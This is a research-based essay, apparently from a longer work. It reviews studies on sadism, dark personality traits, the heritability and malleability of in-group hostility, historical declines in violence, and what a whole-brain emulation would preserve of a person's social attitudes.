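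Afterwards the students rated how happy, excited and aroused they felt. Among those with high sadism scores, students who had killed bugs reported considerably more pleasure than those who had chosen something else. Among those with low scores, killing made no difference to reported pleasure. Students who killed more bugs also reported more pleasure. But Buckels and colleagues did not measure anyone's mood beforehand, so killing may not have raised it. The more sadistic students who chose not to use the grinder were in an unusually poor mood, perhaps because they regretted their choice, and their low mood accounts for part of the gap.

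A second experiment replaced the bugs with a human victim. Another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. Before each round, both sides chose how loud a blast of noise the loser would hear, and the opponent always chose silence. When blasting took no effort, students with higher scores for sadism, psychopathy or narcissism gave stronger blasts. In another condition, students had to count letters in nonsense text before each blast, and only sadism predicted who would do this work. This is better evidence of a desire to hurt people than the choice of an unpleasant job, though only 39 students were in that condition.

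The insect task has become popular, but it has also drawn objections. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* points out that killing a bug probably distresses people much less than torturing a person, and that people consider harm to animals more acceptable. Results also depend on how people regard bugs. According to *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a 2023 review, Andy Martens and colleagues found that participants who saw themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. Some versions of the task also can't distinguish enjoyment from indifference. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (2026), participants operated a machine that seemed to crush ladybirds, then rated how enjoyable, troubling and upsetting it had been. The study combined the three ratings into a single score for negative feeling, so someone who felt nothing and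 someone who enjoyed it could get similar scores.

Circumstances also affect sadistic behaviour. Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues reported in 2021 that boredom makes it more likely. In one of their experiments, people sat within reach of some maggots and a grinder while watching either a dull video or an interesting one. About one in ten put a maggot in the grinder, and nearly all of them were watching the dull video. Most bored people left the maggots alone, so personality still mattered.

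*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports the largest set of experiments, eight studies with 2,255 participants. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive both to people who had provoked them and to people who had done nothing. The link held after Chester and colleagues controlled for general aggressiveness, impulsivity and other dark traits. People with higher scores also felt more pleasure while being aggressive, but only if they believed that the victim had suffered. This pleasure accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression.

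Chester and colleagues found that more sadistic people felt worse after acting aggressively. This is compatible with the bug-killing result because the two studies measured different things. Someone who kills bugs can be more excited than someone who chose to clean toilets, and still be more upset than before they started. In a piece for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester compares the effect to a hangover and suggests that some sadists may seek another victim to relieve it, as a heavy drinker has another drink. If Chester is right, hurting people would not satisfy them for long. The experiments show that their mood worsens, but not that this leads them to look for a new victim.

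The startle reflex provides further evidence that doesn't rely on self-report. Most people startle more at a sudden noise if they are looking at something unpleasant. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* found that people high in sadism startle less in general, and that unpleasant sights increase their reflex less. They are probably less disturbed by things that disturb others, which would remove an obstacle to cruelty but wouldn't make it enjoyable.

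### A common core of dark traits

People who enjoy hurting others tend to have other unattractive traits. Psychologists often study sadism alongside psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and call the four the dark tetrad. Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate people, and narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance. Psychopathy combines meanness, including a lack of empathy, with poor impulse control, as *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core of aversive personality* explains.

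In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all such traits stem from one underlying disposition, called the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. They modelled it on the general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this by a general ability that every test partly measures. Similarly, people who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the rest. Moshagen and colleagues define D as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or maliciously causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The benefit can be money or status, but also a feeling of superiority or enjoyment.

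The definition covers people with different motives. A psychopath may barely notice the harm they do, a Machiavellian may notice and not care, and a sadist may enjoy the harm itself. All three could have the same D score, but only the sadist would make an effort to hurt someone when there was nothing else to gain.

To measure D, *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) reduced 184 questionnaire items about 12 traits to sets of 70, 35 and 16. In the 70-item set, D accounted for 85% of the variation that the items shared, and for six of the 12 traits it left no shared variation unexplained. D explained only three-quarters of what the sadism items had in common, so a taste for cruelty seems to be partly a separate trait. However, the paper selected items that measured D well, which would make the common core look stronger than it is.

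They also tested whether scores predicted what people did with real money. In nine decisions, 537 participants could give up some of their own payment to reduce a stranger's payment by a larger amount. People with higher D scores did this more, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.24, so D accounted for about 5% of the differences between people. D correlated more strongly with ordinary selfishness, at about 0.45. The decisions were only a rough test of sadism, because someone who just wanted to end up with more than the stranger would have made the same choices.

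Researchers also disagree about whether D is a new discovery. Gordon Hodson and colleagues argued in 2018 that the common core of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism is almost the same as a low score on Honesty-Humility, a trait in an established model of personality. D also correlated at 0.92 with the belief that the world is a ruthless competition. Moshagen and colleagues count such beliefs as part of D because people use them to justify harm. But a correlation that high makes it hard to tell a malicious person from someone with a very bleak opinion of everybody else.

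### How many people?

The best prevalence estimates are for psychopathy. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples with 11,497 adults, mostly from Western countries, and estimated that 4.5% of adults were psychopathic, with a margin of error from 1.6% to 7.9%. The estimate fell to 1.2% when they used only the Psychopathy Checklist, a demanding interview-based measure that critics say relies too much on criminal behaviour. A figure of about 2% or more is therefore reasonable, but it depends on where researchers set the cutoff, because psychopathy varies by degrees.

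This figure doesn't measure how many people are sadists, because callous people lack a reason to stop hurting someone but don't necessarily want to hurt anyone. Callousness and sadism do often occur together, though. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* describes research in which people with psychopathic traits were the most likely to enjoy causing harm, especially if they were emotionally cold.

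A more alarming figure is that over 16% of people would like to make others suffer even at a cost to themselves. It comes from the data behind Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2024), *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences*. That research asked why people with darker personalities tend to hold more right-wing views, and did not set out to count sadists. More than 37,000 of the participants completed the 16-item measure of D, answering each item on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These are their raw answers to four of the items, without any adjustment to make the respondents representative of their countries:

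| Statement | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them | Agree or strongly agree | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch if someone they disliked would receive two | Agree or strongly agree | 21.1% |
| Hurting people would make them very uncomfortable | Disagree or strongly disagree | 11.8% |
| Find it hard to see someone suffering | Disagree or strongly disagree | 11.4% |

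Random clicking can't explain the 16.7%. Even if one respondent in ten had picked answers at random, two-fifths of them would have chosen "agree" or "strongly agree", adding only four percentage points. People are also more likely to hide such wishes than to invent them, although a few may enjoy shocking a researcher.

The wording is a bigger problem. The first statement is about "some people", and a respondent might have been thinking of a rapist or of the soldiers who killed their brother. Being willing to go to hell with one's victims suggests a bitter grudge more than enjoyment. The statement must also come from a scale for some other trait, because the 16-item measure has three items from sadism scales, and all three are worded so that a sadist would disagree. More people agreed with the statement than denied that hurting people would make them uncomfortable, so at least one respondent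 in 20 wanted some people to suffer without claiming to be at ease with hurting people in general.

Wishing harm on particular people is evidently much more common than wishing it on people in general. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) discusses a questionnaire about wanting destruction, with items such as getting a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries. In earlier English-language research with the seven-item version, the most common score was the lowest possible.

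The results also depend on who answers the questionnaires. To build the measure of D, Moshagen and colleagues relied largely on volunteers who had heard about it in the media and came to a website to learn their own score. Men made up 64% of the first sample. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* reports on an analysis of 1,791,542 people who have since used the website. A sample that large has almost no random error, but it is still biased if people who wonder how dark they are differ from people who don't. Surveys of volunteers can show which attitudes go together and that some people hold a given attitude, but they can't establish what percentage of a country's population holds it.

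The German Socio-Economic Panel, which follows thousands of households, avoids some of this problem because people don't join it to learn about their dark side. In 2021, about 12% of its respondents agreed at least slightly, on a seven-point scale, that they take revenge for a serious wrong. That supports the idea that a substantial minority is vengeful, though revenge needn't be violent and might include sending an angry letter.

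The evidence suggests that nearly everyone can enjoy a rival's setback or feel satisfied when a cheat is punished. A smaller group, perhaps between a tenth and two-fifths depending on the question or the game, will hold a grudge even when it hurts them, or destroy a stranger's money if nobody can trace it to them. Chester says in the University of Kentucky's *Do sadists feel sad after inflicting pain?* that sadistic impulses "exist in many people, not just violent criminals". But probably no more than a few people in a hundred regularly seek out victims, since even clinical callousness is not much more common, though no survey has counted them properly.

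### Why would cruelty feel good?

Pleasure in punishment is the easiest of these to explain. Punishing a cheat takes time and may provoke a fight, so people who considered only the time and risk would often let the matter go, and cheats would learn to rely on that. Someone who enjoys revenge will punish the cheat anyway, and others will be more careful around that person. The enjoyment could have spread because it deterred exploitation. Schadenfreude and spite may have a similar origin, because when people compete for mates or status, a rival's loss can be as useful as one's own gain.

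Sadism towards harmless victims has no such obvious use. In *Cruelty's Rewards* (2006), the psychologist Victor Nell traced it to hunting. Predators that found struggle, blood and death exciting would have hunted more persistently and eaten better. Nell argued that early humans inherited this excitement, and that once people could understand and intend another's pain, they began to use cruelty for punishment, entertainment and political control. On this account, cruelty began as a side effect of an excitement that helped predators hunt, so it need not have been useful itself at first.

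In replies published with Nell's article, several commentators preferred other explanations. Michael Potegal traced cruelty to fights within a species, in which animals gain by dominating one another. This better explains an interest in the victim's pain, because a rival's signs of pain show who has won, whereas a lion gains from a zebra's death and not from its distress. George Ainslie suggested that people may use cruelty to guard against their own sympathy, which would otherwise get in their way. If so, people would be most cruel when they were most likely to feel sorry for someone.

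These theories are hard to test, because there is little evidence that would distinguish a hunter's thrill from a bully's. The experiments slightly support Potegal. Sadists enjoy aggression only if they think the victim suffered, which fits a pleasure in defeating someone better than a pleasure in blood and noise. But people destroy more money when nobody can tell who did it, and nobody gains a reputation for dominance that way. Natural selection may also never have favoured sadism. It may simply result when someone with very little sympathy takes ordinary pleasure in winning and punishing.

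Research on combatants suggests that people who don't start out cruel may come to enjoy violence. Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and colleagues interviewed former fighters and perpetrators in Uganda, Rwanda and the Congo about appetitive aggression, their term for violence committed for excitement. Some described their first killing as horrible and later ones as thrilling, or said they had come to crave fighting. In several of these groups, people who reported more enjoyment had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Elbert and colleagues think learning to enjoy violence may protect fighters from being overwhelmed by it.

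Martens and colleagues found a faint parallel in the laboratory. Making people kill several bugs at the start led some of them to kill more when they could set their own pace, and those who went on killing felt better about it. However, *Sadism and Personality Disorders* cautions that most research on personality and sadism is correlational and can't show what causes what. The interviews can't show this either, because former fighters were describing events from years before, and those who enjoyed violence may have been unusual from the start or may have stayed fighting longer because they liked it.

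That objection is weaker for the Ugandan child soldiers, many of whom the Lord's Resistance Army had abducted. A prior taste for violence can't explain why those children became soldiers, yet some of them came to find violence exciting. Their commanders rewarded killing and punished reluctance, often brutally, and few people will ever live under such pressure. But the interviews suggest that questionnaires given to students and website visitors in peacetime may undercount the people who could learn to enjoy cruelty.

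## How much of this is inherited, and how much can change?

The Ugandan child soldiers went through similar ordeals, yet only some of them came to find killing exciting. Genes may account for part of a difference like this. Researchers usually estimate how much by comparing twins, but people often misread the results as a measure of how fixed a trait is.

### How twin studies work

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, genes presumably explain the extra resemblance.

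Call the correlation between identical twins I and the correlation between fraternal twins F. The simplest calculation divides the differences between people into three shares:

- genetic differences, known as the heritability: 2 × (I − F)
- upbringing and other experiences that the twins have in common: 2F − I
- experiences that only one twin has, plus errors of measurement: 1 − I

The calculation doubles the gap between I and F because fraternal twins share half of the relevant genes, so the gap reflects only the other half.

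Lewis and Bates (2017), in *The Temporal Stability of In-Group Favoritism Is Mostly Attributable to Genetic Factors*, applied a fuller version of this method to American twins aged 25 to 74. A 1996 survey asked the twins how closely they identified with their race, ethnic group and religion, how much they preferred the company of insiders, and how important it was to marry an insider. Scores correlated at 0.52 between identical twins and 0.30 between fraternal twins. The simple formula gives a heritability of 44%, with shared experiences accounting for 8% of the variation and everything else for 48%. Lewis and Bates's statistical model put the heritability at 36%, but the margin of error ran from 9% to 56%, even with more than 500 complete pairs. When the twins answered again in 2006, the estimate was 45%.

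All such estimates assume that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' are, as Onley, Veselka and colleagues (2013) explain in *Survival of the Scheming*. But identical twins may spend more time together and influence each other more, and the resulting similarity would look like a genetic effect. Heritability can also look too low, because couples tend to have similar politics and their fraternal twins therefore inherit more similar genes than the method assumes.

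### Why a heritable trait can still change

Height is about 80% heritable in rich countries, yet South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier. Better food and health made nearly everyone taller, but genes still explained most of the differences between people who grew up at the same time.

A trait can be genetic and still have a heritability close to zero. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, but most people with fewer have lost some in accidents, so the number of fingers has a heritability close to zero. If everyone were born with the same tendency to favour insiders, a twin study would not detect it. We therefore can't use heritability to determine whether favouritism itself is innate, only to help explain why some people show more of it than others.

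Lewis and Bates also found that people's favouritism in 1996 had a correlation of 0.67 with their favouritism in 2006, the same as for agreeableness, a basic personality trait. On average, someone one standard deviation above the mean in 1996 was about two-thirds of a standard deviation above it ten years later. Genes accounted for 74% of this stability. Changes in favouritism came almost entirely from experiences that only one twin had, although measurement error inflates that share and some of the changes may have been temporary.

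This is good evidence that adults living ordinary lives in one country mostly keep their position relative to other people. It doesn't show how they would respond to a war or to a determined attempt to change their minds. The correlation would have been just as high if everyone's favouritism had fallen by the same amount.

### Hostility may depend more on experience

Lewis and Bates report that genes generally account for a third to a half of the differences in people's attitudes to other groups. In 2014 Gary Lewis, Christian Kandler and Rainer Riemann found that love of one's own group and derogation of others have distinct heritable influences. Genes that make someone more loyal would therefore not necessarily make them more hostile. This agrees with the experiments in which generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders varied separately.

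The results are less consistent for social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups, especially one's own, rank above others. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) reports that earlier studies attribute on average about 30% of the differences between people to genes and 10% to experiences that twins share. But in one earlier German study, the correlation after correction for measurement error was 0.66 for identical twins and 0.62 for fraternal twins, for which the simple formula would give a heritability of only 8%.

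Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German families, including the twins' parents and other siblings, so they could adjust for couples' similarity. After they corrected for measurement error, experiences particular to one person still explained 37% of the differences in social dominance orientation, compared with 14% for authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and tradition. They suggest that families argue about obedience and tradition at home, while people form their views on rival groups mostly elsewhere. The exact shares are uncertain because the questionnaire had only four items on dominance, and the answers to these correlated poorly.

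An experiment on trust also suggests that people learn to be suspicious of others. Reimann, Schilke and Cook (2017), in *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not*, had female twins decide either how much of their own money to send to another player or how much of the other player's money to take. Genes helped explain differences only in how much the twins sent, and shared upbringing only in how much they took. Taking money isn't the same as hating a group, and this single experiment needs repeating. Still, kind and unkind behaviour may not be equally heritable.

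### Dark traits

In 2008 Philip Vernon and colleagues estimated heritabilities of 64% for psychopathy and 59% for narcissism, figures cited in *A Behavioral Genetic Study of the Dark Triad of Personality and Moral Development* (Campbell, Aitken Schermer and colleagues, 2009). Vernon's group then repeated the analysis with a much larger sample of 456 twin pairs. *Beyond the Big Five* (Veselka, Aitken Schermer and Vernon, 2011) reports the new estimates as 34% for psychopathy and 40% for narcissism, but only 1% for Machiavellianism, because fraternal twins were exactly as alike as identical ones on that trait. With only 98 fraternal pairs, however, the margins of error were very wide, running from 1% to 62% for psychopathy and up to 39% even for Machiavellianism.

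Larger studies give a firmer estimate for narcissism. Back, Instinske, Rohm and two colleagues studied 6,715 German twins and relatives, and attributed half of the differences between people in narcissism to genes and half to individual experience (Petrova, 2026, *Narcissism runs in the family, but not because of parenting*). Parents and children resembled each other in narcissism, but only because of their genes.

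Upbringing may matter more for psychopathy. Dotterer, Vazquez and colleagues (2021), in *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences*, asked 1,842 adult Finnish twins how harshly their parents had treated them. Those who remembered harsher treatment were more manipulative, reckless and antisocial, and genes that influence both parenting and these traits did not explain the connection. But they were not noticeably more callous, which is the part of psychopathy closest to cruelty. The twins were recalling events from decades earlier, and antisocial people may have remembered their parents as harsher than they were.

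NEJM Clinician reports that the different parts of psychopathy are 33% to 53% heritable in adolescents, based on 1,912 Swedish twins. That is close to the 30% to 50% that BBC Science Focus' *We’re finally uncovering what really causes narcissism, say scientists* gives for most personality traits, so nothing here suggests that genes fix these dark traits more firmly than a trait like shyness. None of these studies measured sadism, so applying their estimates to the enjoyment of cruelty would be a guess.

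Genes affect kindness too. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* reviews evidence that altruism is substantially heritable and becomes more so with age. In an Australian study described in PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, genes accounted for 58% of the differences in how strongly people endorsed impartial concern for everyone's welfare. By contrast, Campbell and colleagues found no genetic influence on the most principled kind of moral reasoning, which appeals to rights and justice rather than self-interest or law. They tested only 236 pairs, so they could easily have missed a genetic influence, but reasoning about justice may also depend more on learning than caring about others does.

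### When children start to take sides

Favouritism appears early and takes little to trigger. In 2011 Yarrow Dunham, Andrew Baron and Susan Carey published three experiments in which they randomly assigned 140 five-year-olds to groups with no history or competition between them. The children still preferred unfamiliar members of their own group, gave them more, and expected more kindness from them. They also remembered good things about their own group better, so a meaningless label could start to seem justified.

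Dislike of outsiders seems to develop later than favouritism towards one's own group. David Buttelmann and Robert Böhm (2014) asked six- and eight-year-olds to give pleasant and unpleasant things to their own group, another group or a neutral box. As in the adult game with a peaceful pool, the box allowed them to protect insiders without harming anyone. The six-year-olds favoured their own group, but only the eight-year-olds also showed hostility to the other one. We would expect this age gap if children learn hostility, but some inborn traits, such as the changes of puberty, also take years to appear.

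Tobias Raabe and Andreas Beelmann combined 113 studies in 2011 and found that ethnic, racial and national prejudice generally rose until children were between five and seven, then fell slightly until they were about ten. After that there was no general trend, and the differences depended on where the children lived and whom they knew. Older children may have learned to hide some of their prejudices, but the pattern should be more uniform if hostility simply matured on a fixed schedule.

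In 2013 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants of nine and 14 months preferred puppets who were unkind to another puppet if the victim disliked the infant's favourite food. If they are right, a form of hostility to those who are different appears before anyone teaches children about groups.

There is now reason to doubt such results. They belong to a line of research that began in 2007, when Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants overwhelmingly reached for a character who had helped another up a hill rather than one who had pushed it down. ManyBabies, a collaboration of 37 laboratories, later repeated the experiment with 567 infants, and 49% chose the helper, no better than chance. ManyBabies did not test the finding about dissimilar puppets, but that finding came from small samples and also relied on which puppet a baby reached for. The evidence from five-year-olds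 is much stronger, but they have had five years to learn from other people.

### Does bringing groups together help?

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice when people meet as equals and work towards a common goal with the support of those in charge. Salma Mousa (2020) tested this in northern Iraq among Christians displaced by the Islamic State. Mousa organised football leagues and randomly assigned Christian teams to add either Muslim players or more Christians. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and to be training with Muslims six months later.

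But the players were not substantially more likely to eat at a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims in general didn't consistently improve. They had learned to get along with Muslim footballers, a real achievement so soon after a genocidal war, but most of their goodwill didn't extend beyond football.

Whether contact between groups reduces bias depends on the kind of contact. In a study published in 2021, Matt Lowe ran cricket leagues in India for 1,261 young men of different castes. Having teammates from other castes led to more friendships across caste lines and less favouritism towards one's own caste, while having opponents from other castes generally made men less willing to mix. In Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren randomly assigned young Christian and Muslim men to mixed or separate computer classes. After 16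 weeks, the men in mixed classes were no less prejudiced than those in separate classes, but they discriminated less in games with money. This was mainly because men in the separate classes had begun to discriminate more, so the mixed classes seem to have prevented new discrimination more than they reduced what already existed.

Researchers who reviewed the experiments were cautious. In 2019, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green found only 27 studies that randomly assigned people to contact with another group and measured the effect at least a day later. The average reduction in prejudice was encouraging, at about 0.39 standard deviations, but it was smaller for racial and ethnic prejudice. None of the studies tested whether contact reduces racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25. In 2021, Paluck and other colleagues reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice by any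 method. About three-quarters tested brief, cheap interventions. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that journals favored small studies that found large effects by chance.

Jasper Van Assche and colleagues (2023) examined much more survey data, from nearly 64,000 people in 19 countries. People who had more contact with the other group were less prejudiced, and the link was at least as strong among those who felt threatened by that group. Surveys can't rule out that tolerant people seek more contact, but this result counts against the common worry that contact only works when everybody already feels safe.

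Together, these studies show that people can change within months how they treat a particular group, at least when they are young. The studies give much less reason to expect a middle-aged person to lose a general tendency to favour insiders.

### Dark personalities and harsh societies

A person's society may also affect how dark their personality becomes. In *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in “dark” personality across countries*, Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025) compared scores on D, the common core of dark traits, with corruption, inequality, poverty and violence. They used answers from almost 1.8 million people in 183 countries and 144,576 people in the United States. Their data on conditions came from about 20 years earlier, because they expected conditions to affect people while their personalities were forming.

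People from harsher societies had higher average scores, both across countries and across American states. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (2025) describes the relation as clear but moderate. For example, Indonesia and Mexico had higher average scores than Denmark and New Zealand, and Louisiana and Nevada had higher scores than Utah and Vermont. Because this is a moderate relation between averages, people within each place still vary widely.

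This study can't establish that harsh conditions make people darker. Selfish and dishonest people could just as well cause corruption. Measuring conditions earlier doesn't settle which came first, because conditions 20 years ago resemble conditions 40 years ago. Every country's average was also below the middle of the scale, so any people who clicked at random or habitually avoided extreme answers would have made their country look darker than it was. Someone surrounded by beggars may also mean something different by "It is hard for me to see someone suffering" than someone who rarely meets one.

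It is nonetheless plausible that people who grow up among cheats learn to cheat before others cheat them. If conditions have this effect, it may last. ScienceAlert describes a 2021 study that followed more than 1,200 adults for four years and found D more stable than any individual dark trait. The effect of a childhood in a corrupt country could then fade slowly, even in someone who moved to Denmark at 40.

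### Fewer murders and less torture

Over longer periods, some kinds of cruelty have declined greatly. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated from court and coroners' records that the annual homicide rate in western Europe fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people in the Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century. Judges in much of Europe once routinely ordered torture to obtain confessions, and governments abolished the practice in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

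Steven Pinker made these trends famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argued that violence of nearly every kind had declined because states suppressed feuds, trade made other people more valuable alive than dead, and reading and reasoning widened people's sympathies. On his account, human nature includes both violent and peaceful motives, and historical changes have strengthened the peaceful ones.

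Critics dispute how much of this is true. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb argued that rare, enormous wars cause most war deaths, so the decades without a world war since 1945 are far too few to establish a trend. Historians object that medieval population figures are unreliable and that Pinker neglects violence in European colonies. John Langbein argued in the 1970s that judicial torture declined largely because courts no longer needed confessions to punish serious crimes, rather than because judges became more humane. Darius Rejali has documented how police in modern democracies continued to torture people secretly, using methods that leave few marks.

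The fall in homicide holds up best against these objections, because even large errors in the medieval figures wouldn't remove a twentyfold difference. Genetic change is unlikely to explain it, since homicide rates can change much faster than genes do. The US rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980 and was back near its old level by 2000. But these figures mostly count killings among neighbours, relatives and drinking companions, so they show only that people can become far less violent towards members of their own society. Several of the countries where homicide fell were enslaving or conquering outsiders at the same time.

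### Does safety widen people's sympathies?

In a 2015 article and their book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer an explanation of why concern for outsiders grows in some periods and shrinks in others. Their opponents, whom they call evoconservatives, include the political theorist Larry Arnhart and the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner.

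Evoconservatives start from the kind of history that Choi and Bowles modelled and conclude that people evolved to care about insiders and distrust everyone else. They argue that a morality of equal care for strangers works against these feelings, so people won't live up to it for long. In their view, this limits moral progress, and campaigns to push past the limit will waste effort or provoke a backlash. Some philosophers accept this account of human nature and conclude that people need biological moral enhancement.

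Buchanan and Powell accept that exclusion was often useful to early humans but deny that evolution made it permanent. Some water fleas grow defensive spines only when they detect chemicals from predators, because spines take resources to grow and are useless in safe water. Similarly, Buchanan and Powell suggest that people evolved to become hostile to outsiders when they notice signs of danger, such as infectious disease, attack or competition for scarce resources. When medicine, policing and prosperity remove those signs, people can more safely extend their concern to outsiders, which is why they call inclusive morality a luxury good.

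Critics of evoconservatism cite the abolition of slavery, the spread of human rights and laws against cruelty to animals as evidence against a low ceiling on human sympathy. Concern for animals is especially hard to explain by group competition, since a hen can't return a favour or join an alliance. Evoconservatives can reply that a law may reflect the efforts of a committed minority rather than what most people feel. But millions of people make some sacrifices to support these norms, so any ceiling must be well above the level of sympathy that small warring bands would have needed.

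Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts that hostility will rise when danger returns, or when people merely believe it has. This fits the experiments in which threat made players attack, and the increase in open dehumanization after terrorist attacks. It may also explain why propagandists compare minorities to rats and lice, which carry disease. But evoconservatives also expect backsliding, because they think inclusive norms are always under strain. The two views differ more clearly about long periods of safety. Buchanan and Powell expect concern for outsiders to keep growing as long as safety lasts and institutions support that concern, while evoconservatives expect it to level off well short of impartiality.

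So far, favouritism looks more like a trait that can change only within limits. If safety removed it, people in safer countries should be less biased, but Romano and colleagues found no link between favouritism and the rule of law or exposure to disease. The idea that safety reduces bias fits hostility better, since hostility appears later in childhood, varies more with experience and responds to threat. Safety could therefore reduce hatred of outsiders even if evoconservatives are right that people will always prefer their own group.

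Hostility may depend on circumstances and still be easier to provoke in some people than in others. Hatemi, McDermott and colleagues, in *Fear as a Disposition and an Emotional State*, found that people more prone to social fear had more negative opinions of out-groups, and they treat fearfulness as partly genetic. Two neighbours who have lived peacefully for 40 years may seem equally tolerant, but one may turn hostile more readily than the other when an epidemic or a war begins.

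## Which of these traits would a faithful emulation carry unchanged?

A brain scan would copy an adult as they were on the day of the scan, including both inborn and learned attitudes. If a woman of 50 is wary of strangers partly because of her genes, and hates a neighbouring people because its soldiers killed her father, a faithful emulation of her would start with both attitudes. Whether an attitude is inborn or learned may affect how easily it changes later.

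Lasting attitudes seem to depend more on the brain's structure than on its activity from moment to moment. During deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. *Structural brain preservation* reports that these patients' long-term memories and personalities come through largely intact, as do those of avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) expect scanning to lose anything that exists only as current activity, so an upload would probably forget the last moments before the scan. It should still keep a grudge held for 30 years, though it might lose a brief irritation felt just before the scan.

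*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than finer molecular details. Their median estimate of the chance that a well-preserved brain holds enough information for a successful emulation was only about 40%. That median does not reflect a consensus, since answers to a similar question about recovering memories clustered around 75% and around 10%.

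Only about one in 13 of the invited neuroscientists took part in the survey. It also asked about memories such as a route through a maze, so we can only infer that the brain stores hatreds in the same way. But hating a particular people requires remembering who they are.

### How much detail would social emotions need?

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish 11 levels of detail at which engineers could model a brain, from whole mental functions at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. Most participants in the workshop behind their report expected a successful emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. The last column of this table is an inference from what each level includes.

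| Level | What the model adds | What it might preserve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons, changing synapses | Loyalties and grudges, if connections store them |
| 5 | Ion channels, electrical currents, state of chemical modulation | How strongly someone reacts in different moods |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | How moods build up and fade |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | Slow changes, such as forming a new attachment |

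John Fiala, a workshop participant, thought a model would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals contribute. Others thought that even individual characteristics would require at least level 5.

Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish degrees of success. A "species generic" emulation would behave and learn like a human being without being any particular person. It would presumably take sides as readily as people do, but it would have no old enemies. An "individual" emulation would resemble one person's brain more than any other brain and keep most of that person's memories and skills. An upload could meet this standard and still have forgotten the massacre that made the original person hate somebody.

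A model of the brain is more likely to get the chemistry wrong than anything else. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation would probably have to include all the interactions of neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how brain circuits work, because they affect mood, learning and perception. Scientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators in 2008. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, sensors can still track only a small fraction of such signals in a living brain.

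In nursing rats, suckling makes certain neurons release oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a neuromodulator, inside the brain. The oxytocin excites those same neurons and prepares them to release more, until they fire in synchronized bursts that send oxytocin into the blood and make the milk flow. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, describe this as a functional rewiring that depends on the animal's state. They quote the neurobiologist Cornelia Bargmann, who concluded from research on worms and crustaceans that a wiring diagram shows only potential connections, and that context and internal states determine how information flows through them. An upload made from wiring alone might therefore have all the circuits for tenderness or rage but never enter the states that activate them.

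The brain also responds to hormones from glands that a brain scan would leave out. The makers of an upload would have to supply the hormones from a model of the body. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to be fairly simple compared with modelling the brain, because it involves perhaps 2,500 substances whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer. But somebody would have to choose the levels, because a scan of a man's brain doesn't show how much testosterone his body would have made later.

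In the interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (Muehlhauser 2014), Koene, a neuroscientist, objected that Sandberg and Bostrom had concentrated on scanning and neglected how to work out what each part of the brain does with its inputs. He suspected that the timing of neurons' firing would be enough in much of the brain, but that modellers would need finer detail in places, for example to distinguish types of synaptic receptor. Neuromodulators act through receptors, so the circuits for social emotions may well be among those places. Researchers still don't agree on what would count as good enough, as the doctoral student Jeffrey Brown says in the McGovern Institute's article.

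### Testing a copy against the original

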